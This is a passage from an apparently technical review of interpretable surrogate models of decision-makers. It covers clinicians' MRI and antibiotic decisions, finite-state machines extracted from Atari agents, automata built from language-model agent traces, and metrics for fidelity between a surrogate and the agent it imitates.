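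With three conditions, a belief can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one condition, and the centre means all three are equally likely. A patient's history becomes a path through the triangle, and the decision boundary is a straight line across it. One typical patient with normal functioning stayed close to this line and had an MRI at about half of the visits. Another moved from mild impairment toward dementia and had an MRI at every visit.

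Hüyük and colleagues suggest using these paths to audit decisions. In one case, the fitted policy strongly favoured an MRI at the first two visits, but the patient did not have one until the third. That scan moved the belief to near-certain impairment, and the researchers concluded that the diagnosis could have come 12 months earlier. They called a diagnosis belated if the patient had no MRI at a visit where the fitted policy made one the more likely action, and a later MRI brought the belief in one condition to at least 90%. By this definition, 6.5% of all patients had a belated diagnosis, as did 9.3% of patients over 75.

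They also looked for scans that may have been unnecessary. The model estimates how each possible result would change the doctor's belief, so they could calculate what the doctor would have believed if a scan had come out differently. They counted a scan as uninformative if no possible result would have changed the belief much. About 19% of MRIs met this definition. Among patients who already had signs of impairment at their first visit, 26% did.

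### Why the audit results are uncertain

These percentages depend on how well the model describes normal practice. The usual measure of this is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen visit with an MRI a higher score than a randomly chosen visit without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. INTERPOLE's AUC was 0.60, compared with 0.61 for the recurrent network.

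Hüyük and colleagues take this near-tie as evidence that a readable model sacrifices little or no accuracy. But both numbers are low, and later work suggests that 0.61 was easy to beat. *Contextualized Policy Recovery* (Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues, 2023) reports 0.66 for plain logistic regression on the same task and about 0.72 for recurrent networks. *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) reports an AUC of only 0.44 for its own run of INTERPOLE, which is worse than guessing.

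A model can describe a policy correctly and still have a low AUC if doctors are inconsistent, but a low AUC makes it hard to call any single decision a mistake. Suppose doctors order an MRI with 70% probability at every visit, regardless of the patient. An MRI is then always the more likely action. Over three visits, 42% of patients would still, by chance, have a visit without a scan followed by a visit with one. They would all meet the first part of the definition of a belated diagnosis. Only the second part, the rise to 90% certainty, would reduce the number, and that certainty is an estimate from the model.

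The records also leave out many reasons for not ordering a scan. A patient may have refused, or may have had a recent scan elsewhere. ADNI is a research study that scans volunteers on a schedule, so some scans may be missing because none was scheduled, and a model of those cases would describe the study's protocol rather than a doctor's judgement.

Pace and colleagues found a similar figure with a different model. They looked for visits where their model gave an MRI at least a 90% chance but the doctor did not order one, and found that in 6.7% of patients a later MRI appeared to correct the omission. This gives the 6.5% only some support, because both models used nearly the same records with the same gaps, and similar totals do not show that the two methods identified the same patients. It seems reasonable to use either list to choose cases for a doctor to review, but not to estimate how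 often doctors make mistakes.

Hüyük and colleagues state that INTERPOLE only describes how a person is "effectively" behaving and does not identify the person's real intentions. On this view, the fitted beliefs are a compact summary of the choices in the records, and a doctor who never thought in probabilities could still have made those choices. That aim is defensible, but it is weaker than what an audit needs, because judging whether a doctor should have ordered a scan sooner requires knowing what the doctor knew at the time.

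### What clinicians preferred

Hüyük and colleagues also surveyed nine clinicians from four countries, without saying which method was their own. They showed the clinicians one patient's history in three forms: the latest action and result only, the full list of actions and results, and the path of beliefs through the triangle. All nine preferred the path. The clinicians then compared two descriptions of the same kind of policy, one using decision boundaries and one using a reward function, which assigns a value to each outcome. Seven of the nine preferred the decision boundaries.

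This is useful evidence about presentation, but it doesn't show that the preferred description is accurate. Each question asked the clinicians which picture most readily expressed a given hypothesis. One clinician chose the triangle for the hypothesis that an MRI had revealed the patient's impairment, then said the hypothesis was false. In the clinician's view, the symptom rating had already made the impairment apparent, and guidelines recommend MRI mainly to exclude other causes, such as conditions that need surgery. If that is right, INTERPOLE misrepresents the purpose of the scan, because it models an MRI as a way to find out how far the dementia has progressed.

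Other comments suggest that the format mattered as much as the content. One clinician always preferred pictures to tables. Another found the triangle clearest but said it showed the least data. This clinician also noted that it implied a direct route from normal functioning to dementia, whereas most people would think of a progression through mild impairment. The survey did not ask anyone to predict a doctor's next decision from the model or to find an error in it, though either task would have tested understanding more directly.

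### Explaining decisions by goals

The reward functions in the survey came from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the main alternative to explaining a person's policy directly. IRL starts with recorded behaviour and looks for a reward that would make this behaviour close to the best possible. In a common version, the probability of an action is

π(a | x) = exp(Q(x, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(x, a′)),

where x is the recorded situation and Q(x, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a. For MRI scans, the explanation might be that doctors value an early diagnosis highly and the cost of a scan less highly.

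This formula has the same shape as INTERPOLE's, but it uses expected reward in place of distance. Hüyük and colleagues argue that this makes the explanation less direct, because a reader who knows the reward still has to work out which action would collect the most of it by planning over all the results that future tests might give. The same calculation makes the model hard to fit, and they show that finding the direction for even one adjustment to the model's parameters is at least as hard as solving the whole planning problem. IRL also usually assumes that the person acts nearly optimally, and many versions assume that the person's beliefs are accurate. On the ADNI task, two IRL methods had AUCs of 0.51 and 0.54.

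Goals have an advantage over decision boundaries as explanations. If a hospital bought a cheaper scanner, a decision boundary fitted to old records would be out of date, but a reward function that separates cost from benefit could in principle predict how doctors would respond. Goals are also closer to what people usually mean by a reason.

The assumption that experts act well can also be useful, because it suggests that seemingly wrong decisions may depend on information missing from the records. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else, but the dataset does not include blood pressure. Ordinary IRL would conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions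 are poor, even though every decision was correct.

Their method estimates how much missing information it would take to make all the decisions look sensible. It first fits an ordinary reward function to the records and holds it fixed. It then adds a separate adjustment to the reward for each patient, keeping the adjustments as small as possible while making the recorded actions look nearly optimal. The average size of the adjustments indicates how much relevant information may be missing. In a cancer simulator, this average rose from 0.54 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more information.

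They then applied the method to decisions about low blood pressure in intensive care. The records included 14 clinical measurements and the time. Ordinary IRL matched 63% of the doctors' actions, and IRL with the adjustments matched about 89%. The method chooses each patient's adjustment after seeing what the doctor did for that patient, so the 89% is not a prediction accuracy in the usual sense. The result means that a moderate amount of unrecorded context could account for most of the decisions that looked poor.

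But some of those decisions may really have been poor. The method assumes that doctors are nearly optimal, so it attributes any inconsistency to missing information, while an audit that assumes the records are complete attributes the same inconsistency to the doctor. We can't tell from the records alone which is right. For the ADNI patients with apparently late diagnoses, someone would need to find out what the doctors knew, for example by reading their notes or asking them.

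### Trees and weights that depend on history

Later methods dropped the model of beliefs and tried to connect measurements to actions more directly. Pace and colleagues objected that INTERPOLE shows how a belief leads to an action but not how a particular test result does. Their method, POETREE, uses a decision tree that runs once per visit. Its inputs are the patient's latest results and a short list of numbers that summarises earlier visits. Each leaf gives an action, a new summary to pass to the next visit, and a prediction of the patient's next results. (The next section covers other ways to give a surrogate a memory.)

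The tests in the tree are soft, meaning that each one gives a patient a probability of going right instead of a definite direction. The probability depends on a weighted sum of all the inputs. Soft tests let the algorithm improve the tree gradually, as it would a neural network. To make the finished tree readable, the researchers keep only the input with the largest weight at each test, so a reader sees a simplified version of the model.

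On the ADNI data, the tree recommends another MRI for a patient with a small hippocampus and moderate symptoms, and no more scans once dementia is clear, which agrees with published guidance. Pace and colleagues say that INTERPOLE cannot represent the drop in scans after a dementia diagnosis. This seems overstated, because a straight line can separate any corner of a triangle from the other two, but it may be true of the policy they fitted.

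They also built a simulated task in which a doctor treats anyone who has tested positive in the last three steps. POETREE had an AUC of 0.99 and INTERPOLE 0.84. A rule about the last three results is hard to express as a belief about whether a patient is ill, so each method did best on a simulation that suited its assumptions.

Five practising UK clinicians scored how well they understood each model. An ordinary decision tree with no memory got 9.3 out of 10, POETREE 8.3, INTERPOLE 7.3 and a recurrent network with a feature-importance analysis 0.3. But the ordinary tree's AUC on ADNI was 0.53, so the model that clinicians understood best predicted the doctors' decisions hardly better than chance.

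Deuschel and colleagues took a different approach, which they call contextualized policy recovery (CPR). They argue that doctors do not follow one fixed rule, because a patient's history changes how much each new measurement matters. In CPR, a recurrent network reads the history and produces a set of weights, and a logistic regression then applies these weights to today's measurements:

P(order) = σ(θₜ · xₜ), with θₜ = g(history).

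Here xₜ is the list of current measurements, θₜ is the list of weights for this patient at this visit, g is the recurrent network, and σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. A reader can see exactly how much each current measurement contributed to the predicted decision.

The table compares AUCs for the ADNI task and for the decision to give antibiotics to intensive care patients. Deuschel and colleagues collected the figures, partly from earlier papers.

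| Model | MRI scan | Antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| INTERPOLE | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| POETREE | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| CPR | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Recurrent networks | 0.71–0.72 | 0.83–0.84 |

CPR nearly matches the recurrent networks on both tasks. Its lead over POETREE is less certain than it looks in the table, because their scores come from different experiments. In Pace and colleagues' tests on the antibiotics task, a recurrent network had an AUC of 0.67, far below the 0.83 that Deuschel and colleagues report for the same general type of model. Much of the difference between POETREE and CPR may therefore come from how the two teams prepared the data and trained their models.

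The MRI task may also be too simple to tell these methods apart. It has only a few possible inputs, and Deuschel and colleagues found that fitting a separate logistic regression to each combination of inputs at each visit gave an AUC of 0.71, almost as high as CPR's. Adding the patient's age and gender raised CPR's AUC to 0.763. INTERPOLE did not have this information, which is another reason to doubt that its list of late diagnoses reflects mistakes by doctors.

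According to the weights, patients usually stay on or off antibiotics from one step to the next. Patients already on antibiotics are less likely to continue when their creatinine is high, a possible sign of kidney damage. Deuschel and colleagues interpret this as a shift in the doctor's priorities from treating the infection to avoiding side effects. That interpretation is plausible and fits medical knowledge, but the weights describe only an association in the records.

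CPR is also only partly readable. It shows how today's creatinine level affected the prediction, but not why creatinine has that weight for this patient, because the recurrent network sets the weight. For a decision that depends mostly on the patient's history, this leaves out the most important part. Deuschel and colleagues offer a second version in which every past measurement also makes a visible contribution, but a network still sets the weights, and its AUC on antibiotics was slightly lower, at 0.79 to 0.80.

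### Recent models of clinical decisions

Newer work suggests that a simple model can do well if given the right facts about the past. Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2024), in *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?*, compared models of doctors' decisions in Alzheimer's disease, rheumatoid arthritis, sepsis and chronic lung disease. Simple models that saw only the present did much worse than neural networks, but they became competitive when given a few facts about recent visits and some totals over the whole history. However, models with similar average accuracy made different kinds of errors at different stages of treatment, so they could give a reader different impressions of the same doctors.

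A patient's current treatment often outweighs the rest of their history in predicting the next treatment decision. Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, trained decision trees on records of patients with rheumatoid arthritis, and the trees mostly learned to continue the previous treatment. The researchers therefore used one tree to predict whether a patient will switch treatments and another to predict the new treatment for those who do. A third tree handles the first visit, when there is no earlier drug to continue.

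This version had an AUC of 0.949 for arthritis, compared with 0.920 for a single tree and 0.918 for a recurrent network. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the trees had AUCs of 0.860 to 0.869 and the recurrent network 0.881. All of these AUCs are far higher than those for MRI scans, so a readable model can predict some clinical decisions about as well as a neural network.

They do not show that the model captures the doctors' reasons equally well. Most arthritis patients stay on the same drug from one visit to the next, and a model can get much of its accuracy from that alone. Correctly predicting that a doctor will continue a treatment does little to explain why. The tree for switching is more informative, showing for example that among patients taking no drug of this type or only a conventional one, those with more active disease are more likely to change treatment.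 An AUC for that tree alone would better indicate how well the model explains the decisions readers are likely to ask about.

Matsson and colleagues also have a different aim, which is to recommend the most common treatment for each group of patients, on the grounds that it reflects the judgement of many doctors. A tree that averages over doctors suits that aim, but it may not describe any one doctor, as Bain and Sammut found with their pilots.

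In some records, even the actions are missing. Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO*, studied 78 children on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs. The data did not include what the clinicians did, so the researchers inferred it from changes in the readings. They recorded an action if the oxygen level in a child's blood changed by more than 25 mmHg within an hour, but that level can also change without intervention. Three of the four "actions" in the study are measurements of the patient, and only the concentration of oxygen supplied is a setting that clinicians control directly. A model trained on these labels may partly describe the children's physiology instead of the clinicians' decisions.

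In the same study, plain action agreement can mislead because nothing changes in most hours. A model that always predicts "no change" would agree with the clinicians most of the time but explain none of their interventions. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues therefore used measures that give rare actions more weight. Their best imitator was a large pretrained network, which is not readable, but they trained small decision trees to predict where it disagreed with the clinicians. For the oxygen setting, disagreement was concentrated among children who were receiving more than 36% oxygen and whose setting had changed little in the past hour. Readers can use such a tree to see where to be cautious about the imitator, though it does not explain the clinicians' decisions.

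Comparing doctors is harder still. In *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026), each oncologist had treated different patients, so differences in their choices could come from the patients rather than from how the oncologists decide. Even a single doctor may not follow one policy throughout a case, because, as *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) points out, a clinician's aims change as a patient's condition develops. A clinician might first try to stabilise a patient with sepsis and later to reduce the drugs. A surrogate that fits one rule to the whole stay would blend the two aims and could make the clinician seem indecisive.

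## How are agents with memory imitated?

A doctor remembers last month's test result, and some neural networks carry a memory from one step to the next. A surrogate that sees only the current observation cannot imitate such an agent. For example, suppose an agent in a corridor sees a red or green light at the first step and moves forward. At the second step it sees a fork that always looks the same, and it turns left if the light was red and right if it was green.

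A surrogate that receives only the current observation gets the same input at the fork whichever turn is correct. If both colours are equally common, it will be wrong there half the time, however large it is and however many recordings it trains on. If it gives each turn a probability of 50%, a reader will conclude that the agent chooses at random, although the agent is completely predictable.

Overall fidelity can hide the problem. If the light is red in 90% of episodes, a surrogate that always turns left matches the agent at every first step and at 90% of second steps. Its fidelity is 95%, even though it ignores the color of the light, which is the only thing the agent had to remember.

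One remedy is to add some of the agent's history to the surrogate's input, as Bratko did when he included the direction of the previous push. This works if the researcher knows how far back to look. In a corridor 50 steps long, the surrogate would need 50 observations to recover one fact about the light. The alternative is to give the surrogate a small memory that it updates at every step, such as INTERPOLE's beliefs or the state of a finite-state machine.

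### From a recurrent network to a finite-state machine

A Moore machine is a finite-state machine with one action for each memory state. A memory state is what the machine has retained, as opposed to the state of the environment. A table gives the next memory state for each pair of current memory state and observation. In the corridor, a red light moves the machine to "saw red" and a green light moves it to "saw green". The action in both is "forward". Observing the fork then moves the machine from "saw red" to a memory state with the action "left", or from "saw green" to one with the action "right".

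A recurrent network also updates a memory at every step, but its memory is a list of numbers that can take endlessly many values. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, converted such networks into Moore machines in five steps:

1. Run the trained network and record its memory and the features it extracts from each observation.
2. Train two small networks, called quantised bottlenecks, one for the memory and one for the features. Each compresses its input into a code whose entries are all −1, 0 or 1, and then reconstructs the input from the code.
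3. Insert the bottlenecks into the original network, so that everything it remembers or sees passes through the codes. If its behaviour changes, train it further to match the original action probabilities.
4. Run the modified network, treat each distinct code as one memory state or one observation, and list the transitions that occur.
5. Merge equivalent memory states, and merge observations that always have the same effect.

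Two memory states are equivalent if the agent takes the same action in both and any given observation leads from both to equivalent states. The agent takes the same action in "saw red" and "saw green", but observing the fork leads from them to states that aren't equivalent, so the algorithm keeps them separate.

The method recovered the smallest correct machine in 11 of 12 trials on three synthetic tasks with known solutions. Unlike other methods, it requires access to the inside of the network. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes fitting a machine to a recurrent network's recorded decisions. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) covers transformers, the type of network behind language models, and builds the machine from the network's outputs on chosen sequences.

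### Atari agents that did not need the screen

Koul and colleagues then converted networks that play six Atari games. The ranges in the table cover four choices of code length.

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | Memory states | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
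| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

A machine with only one observation can't respond to the screen. The Freeway agent pressed "up" at every step. The Bowling agent played a fixed opening and then repeated a loop of actions, a pattern that is hard to notice by watching it play. In Pong, each observation led to the same memory state whatever came before, so Koul and colleagues concluded that this agent reacted to the screen without using memory.

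The lower scores in Breakout and Space Invaders came from rare situations that the bottlenecks reconstructed badly. In Breakout, for example, the player has to press "fire" to continue after clearing the first board. The machine never pressed it, so the game timed out. As with VIPER, these figures are game scores and don't measure how often the machine chose the same action as the original agent.

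Two of the three researchers later revisited the method with new colleagues and newly trained networks. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) argue that the merging in the fifth step obscures how the agent decides. In their smallest machine for Pong, frames from quite different moments of play all led to the same memory state.

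The reason is probably that the recordings fill so little of the transition table. One of the original Pong machines had 373 memory states and 372 observations before merging, or 138,756 possible combinations, and the network can have encountered only a small fraction of them. The merging algorithm can fill in the rest in whatever way gives the smallest machine, so the finding that Pong needs no memory may be partly a result of the missing entries.

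Danesh and colleagues instead kept the large machine and collapsed only the stretches where each memory state always led to the same next one. This left the decision points, where the next memory state depends on the observation. A Pong machine with 384 memory states had only one important decision point, at the start of each round, where the agent entered one of three loops. The choice depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds.

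To test whether such choices mattered, they deleted branches one at a time and kept each deletion that did not lower the score. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could remove every decision point this way, leaving a fixed sequence of button presses.

The networks may still have used the screen, since most of the machines branched on it before the deletions. These included the machine for Bowling, although the Bowling network studied in 2018 had not used the screen. Deleting branches changes the agent's actions, so it tests whether the agent needs an observation to score well, not whether it uses one. Danesh and colleagues compare this to a driver who picks between two equally good routes by whether the temperature is odd or even. An accurate explanation of the driver's choice has to mention the temperature, even though the driver would arrive just as quickly without it.

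The games were also deterministic, so the same actions always produced the same screens and a memorised sequence was enough. Observations mattered more in control tasks with random elements. The pole-balancing machine had two decision points and could be read as a sensible rule, for example switching from a push left to a push right once the pole's velocity became positive. The lunar lander machine had 184 or 230, depending on the code length, too many to describe briefly. In versions of Atari with added randomness, different episodes passed through mostly different memory states, and the researchers could not tell whether their method had failed or the networks had memorised many sequences.

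### Automata for language-model agents

A language-model agent repeatedly reads a text containing its task and what has happened so far, then writes its next action, which may be a message or a call to a tool such as a search engine. The growing text serves as its memory. Long transcripts are almost never identical, so a table of exact steps would have a new entry for nearly everything the agent did. Outsiders also often have only the transcripts, so they cannot insert bottlenecks.

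*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) starts by grouping the agent's steps. A language model reads the transcripts of 20 runs of the same task and proposes categories for the agent's actions and for the responses it received. The model then merges categories that mean the same thing and replaces every step in each run with a pair of labels, one for the action and one for the response.

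An older algorithm, Alergia, turns these sequences of labels into a Markov chain, an automaton with a probability for each move between states. It arranges the runs in a tree, where two runs share a path for as long as their events are the same, and counts how many runs take each branch. It then merges nodes if what follows them is statistically similar, and converts the counts into probabilities.

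In the corridor, the tree has one fork after a red light and another after a green light. The agent always goes left at the first and right at the second, so with enough runs Alergia keeps the forks apart, and the automaton preserves the agent's memory of the light. With only two or three runs of each kind, the statistical test might miss the difference, and Alergia would then merge the forks and lose that memory. Twenty runs is not many for a long task, and the less common branches of an ATLAS automaton are based on very few of them.

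The automata show patterns that are hard to see in a single transcript. In one task, once the agent had seen everything it needed to finish, it finished immediately in 30% of cases and kept exploring in the rest. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say they don't know exactly why.

They evaluated the automata on 12 tasks in two ways. First, they used the automata to guide smaller language models. The most effective version followed the small model's progress through the automaton and suggested one step at a time. This raised one small model's success rate from 5.0% to 28.3% and another's from 1.7% to 38.3%, with 60 runs in each condition. Giving the first model a summary of the most common successful path lowered its success rate to 1.7%.

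Second, they simplified the automata to explain how the agent succeeds, cutting one from 57 states to 7 and another from 41 to 7. Simplifying the second automaton merged a step important for success into a large group of exploratory steps.

The first test shows that the automata contain useful information about the tasks, but not that they describe the agent accurately. A model that recorded only the best route would be useful as guidance even if it misdescribed an agent that often left that route. ATLAS does not report how well the automata predict new runs by the same agent, and a study of whether people understand them is planned but not yet done.

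### What the labels leave out

An automaton can only show distinctions that its labels make. Suppose a programming agent runs its tests, submits its work if they pass and edits the code if they fail. If the label is "ran tests", the automaton will show the agent submitting or editing apparently at random. If the labels are "tests passed" and "tests failed", it will show the rule. But if every error message gets its own label, few events will repeat and the automaton will be little more than a list of the recorded runs.

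ATLAS puts the action and the response into one label. This helps with cases like this one, but it also means the probabilities describe the agent and its environment together. If two branches leave a state, either the agent may have chosen differently or the same command may have produced a different result.

The language model that writes the labels may also discard details that the agent responds to. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, gave GPT agents a list of 24 numbers showing where other agents stood on a circle, and asked them to advance, stay or move back. In one version each number came with the midpoint of its segment of the circle, and in the other with the segment's two ends. The numbers were the same in both, but the change shifted an average of 29% of the probability from some actions to others, compared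 with about 9% when an identical prompt was repeated. Most people would give both versions the same label, and an automaton built from that label would make the agent look inconsistent.

Coarse labels have the opposite problem, because they make different agents look alike. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) label each message by simple rules, such as the name of the tool it calls, and build automata of 7 to 43 states for 12 public datasets. One automaton, built from four language models' runs on a set of customer-service tasks, could replay each model's runs perfectly. They take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the sequence of events more than the model does. If so, much of what a reader learns from such an automaton is about the software around the agent.

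### Testing on new runs

Fidelity is rarely reported for readable models of language-model agents, and the reported tests measure different things. Cho and colleagues use replay fitness, which is the share of a new run that the automaton can follow before it reaches a missing transition. Their automata scored at least 0.997 on runs that were not used to build them. But fitness only measures whether the automaton allows a sequence, so an automaton that allowed every sequence would score 1. Theirs rejected at least 99.9% of runs whose events had been shuffled, on the eight datasets tested. Fitness distinguished successful runs from failed ones no better than chance.

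A stricter test measures the probability the automaton assigns to the event that comes next. Averaged over five datasets, the typical probability was about 0.18 for a model that uses only the overall frequency of each event, 0.53 for the automaton, and 0.60 for the best model that also used several earlier events (converted from reported cross-entropies of 2.44, 0.93 and 0.73 bits). The automaton therefore captures most of the predictable structure but misses some of the dependence on earlier events.

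It misses this by design, because Cho and colleagues merge all points in the tree that have the same last event, so the automaton's state records only that event. In the corridor it would merge the two forks and give each turn a probability of 50%. Its score also covers all messages, including replies from tools and users. A reply that always follows a tool call is easy to predict without any information about how the agent decides.

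Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, check whether a model of an agent needs to remember more than the latest event. Their method, TraceToChain, compares a Markov chain based on the latest event with one based on the latest two, and penalises the second for its extra parameters. They fitted chains to half of the runs and used the other half to test the predicted share of runs that succeed within a given number of steps, where the largest error was 0.053. However, the runs came from controlled simulations, and the test covers only when an agent succeeds, not what it does on the way.

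A better test would hold out whole runs, fix the labels before looking at those runs, and score only the agent's own actions. It would compare the automaton with a model that uses only the last event. It would also report separately on cases where the same event led to different actions, because an average over all steps can hide the results for those cases.

A surrogate that does well on held-out data may still predict poorly when the agent is in operation. Ezaki and colleagues trained three statistical surrogates to predict their agents' choices, one for each way of describing the circle. All three passed a test on held-out artificial situations, but the researchers dropped two after a check showed that the training data did not adequately cover the situations that arise when the agents interact. The third needed revision before they tested it on 44 new runs, where its average predictions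 improved but it still got some outcomes wrong. These agents had no memory, so agents with long transcripts are likely to be harder to imitate.

Testing against real behaviour is feasible, though. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compares agents by the probability each gives to the same recorded actions. This produces no readable model. In a check that ran eight agents, the distances based on these probabilities ranked the 28 pairs in nearly the same order as the measured differences in behaviour (a rank correlation of 0.95).

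*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough held-out test of a readable model, though in a much simpler setting. People and four language models played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against simple bots. Wang and colleagues fitted short Python programs to their choices instead of an automaton. Each program updates an internal memory after every round. A language model wrote and revised the programs, and the search favoured simple programs that predicted held-out choices well. The best programs predicted new games about as well as a recurrent network for people and one of the language models, and better than the network for the other three.

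The program for people tracks how often the opponent plays each move. The programs for two Gemini models use a larger table, which tracks how the opponent's next move depends on the previous one, and the program for GPT 5.1 uses an even larger table. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why these three models won more often than people did. They call the programs hypotheses, not established mechanisms, and their results support this caution. When they refitted the numbers in each program to another agent's games, the programs for the Gemini models and GPT 5.1 were almost interchangeable, losing at most 0.017 in average likelihood. The games give good evidence that these models remember more about an opponent than people do, but little evidence about whether a given model uses the smaller or the larger table.

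## How is agreement between surrogate and agent measured?

Wang and colleagues scored their programs by the probability each one gave to a player's actual moves. Most studies of surrogate policies use a simpler measure, fidelity, which counts how often the surrogate and the agent choose the same action:

F = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[π̂(sᵢ) = π(sᵢ)].

Here π is the agent's policy, π̂ is the surrogate, and s₁ to sₙ are the tested states. The term after the sum is 1 if both policies choose the same action in state sᵢ and 0 otherwise. A surrogate that matches the agent in 9,200 of 10,000 states has a fidelity of 92%.

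Fidelity matters because a surrogate can't explain an action it would not have taken. If a tree's path ends at "left" and the agent went right, the tests along that path don't explain why the agent went right. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, raise this problem with VIPER. They found that VIPER's explanations succeeded only about 40% of the time in one task from the strategy game StarCraft II, in which two weak units fight a strong enemy.

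A fidelity score can be hard to interpret because the same surrogate can score high or low depending on which states a researcher tests, and a high score may mean only that the agent is easy to predict.

### Comparing fidelity with a constant rule

Suppose an agent pushes left in 80% of the tested states. The rule "always push left" then has a fidelity of 80%, although it ignores the state. A tree with a fidelity of 85% is only five percentage points better than that rule.

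One way to take this into account is to calculate how much of the remaining gap the surrogate closes:

G = (F − B) / (1 − B),

where B is the fidelity of the best constant rule. With B at 80%, a fidelity of 85% closes a quarter of the gap. If the agent used four actions equally often, B would be 25%, and the same fidelity of 85% would close 80% of the gap.

The number of available actions is a poor guide to B. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions in the experiments of Qian and colleagues, so a random guess would be right about 11% of the time. But one agent, trained with PPO, chose only four of them in the recorded states, and another, trained with A2C, chose action 8 in all 173,506. In Road Runner, a chase game with 18 actions, the A2C agent chose action 4 in all 278,159 states. The tree for each A2C agent is a single leaf that matches the agent perfectly. Qian and colleagues rightly say that these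 cases carry no information, but a reader who saw only the fidelity scores would mistake them for the best results in the study.

If the surrogate can see the agent's previous action, it should also beat a rule that repeats that action. For example, if an agent alternates between ten pushes to the left and ten to the right, a rule that always predicts the same direction has a fidelity of 50%, but the repeating rule is wrong only at the switches and has a fidelity of 90%.

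### Whose states to test

A researcher can test a surrogate in the states the agent visits or in the states the surrogate reaches when it is in control. Bastani and colleagues built a small task to show that counting disagreements can favour the wrong policy. The task also shows how much the choice of states matters.

In one version of the task, a player starts at position 0 in a row of positions numbered from −9 to 9 and has 30 time steps. Reaching the right end earns 29.5 points, and reaching the left end earns nothing. A goal worth 30 points lies just below position −8. The agent therefore walks left for eight steps and then goes down. (In the notation of the original theorem, k = 9, T = 30 and α = 0.5.)

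Bastani and colleagues compare two simple surrogates for this agent. One always goes left. It passes through ten positions, from 0 to −9, and agrees with the agent in all of them except −8, where the agent goes down. It misses the goal and earns nothing. The other always goes right and also passes through ten positions. The agent would have gone left in all of them except the right end, where only one action is available, but this surrogate earns 29.5 points.

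The table adds a third surrogate that is not in the original example. It copies the agent at every position to the left of the start but goes right at position 0 and at every position beyond it. The agent has a choice at nine positions on its own route.

| Surrogate | Agreement on its own states | Agreement on the agent's states | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 9 of 10 | 8 of 9 | 0 |
| Always right | 1 of 10 | 0 of 9 | 29.5 |
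| Copies the agent except from 0 rightward | 1 of 10 | 8 of 9 | 29.5 |

The third surrogate has a fidelity of 89% on the agent's states and 10% on the states it reaches itself. It makes only one mistake on the agent's route, but it makes it at the first step, which takes it to positions where it is nearly always wrong. The 89% is the relevant figure for explaining the agent's recorded decisions, while the 10% is relevant for running the surrogate to predict where the agent will end up.

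The agreement score also depends on which time steps are counted. Each surrogate's walk lasts 10 of the 30 steps. If a researcher also counted the 20 steps after the walk ends as agreement, because disagreement is no longer possible, the surrogate that always goes left would score 97% and the one that always goes right would score 70%.

The test states should also come from episodes that the surrogate did not train on. Successive moments in a game are nearly identical, so after a random split of the recorded states, most test states will have a near-copy in the training data. Ezaki and colleagues asked each of their language-model agents about the same state many times, and avoided a similar problem by keeping all the answers for a state on the same side of the split.

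### Why return and fidelity can't replace each other

Bastani and colleagues draw a theorem from this task about increasingly long rows. As the row grows, the surrogate that always goes left disagrees with the agent in a shrinking share of steps but still loses the whole reward. The surrogate that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but never loses more than half a point. Their loss, which replaces fidelity, measures lost return per time step. In the row of 19 positions, it is 1 for always left and about 0.017 for always right, so a method that minimises this loss would choose always right.

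"Always go right" is the better choice for someone who needs a controller, but it is useless as an explanation of the agent because it is wrong about every choice the agent makes on its route. "Always go left" describes most of the route correctly but misses the one decision that earns the points. A surrogate's high return is therefore not evidence of high fidelity, or vice versa.

Combining the two measures into one score does not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues rescale the return to the same range as fidelity and report the average of the two. If we divide the returns in the example by 30 and measure fidelity on each surrogate's own states, "always right" scores 0.54 and "always left" scores 0.45. The surrogate that gets nearly every action wrong therefore scores higher, and a reader who saw only the combined score could not tell.

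### Actions or probabilities

Fidelity compares single actions, but many agents assign a probability to each action, so two almost identical policies can still disagree. If an agent choosing between left and right goes left with probability 0.51 and its surrogate does so with probability 0.49, the agent prefers left and the surrogate prefers right. If the probabilities are instead 0.99 and 0.51, both prefer left, although the agent almost always goes left and the surrogate does so only about half the time.

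The total-variation distance compares the probabilities themselves:

D = ½ Σₐ |π(a | s) − π̂(a | s)|.

It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the policies never choose the same action. In the two cases above, it is 0.02 and 0.48, which better reflects how similar the policies are.

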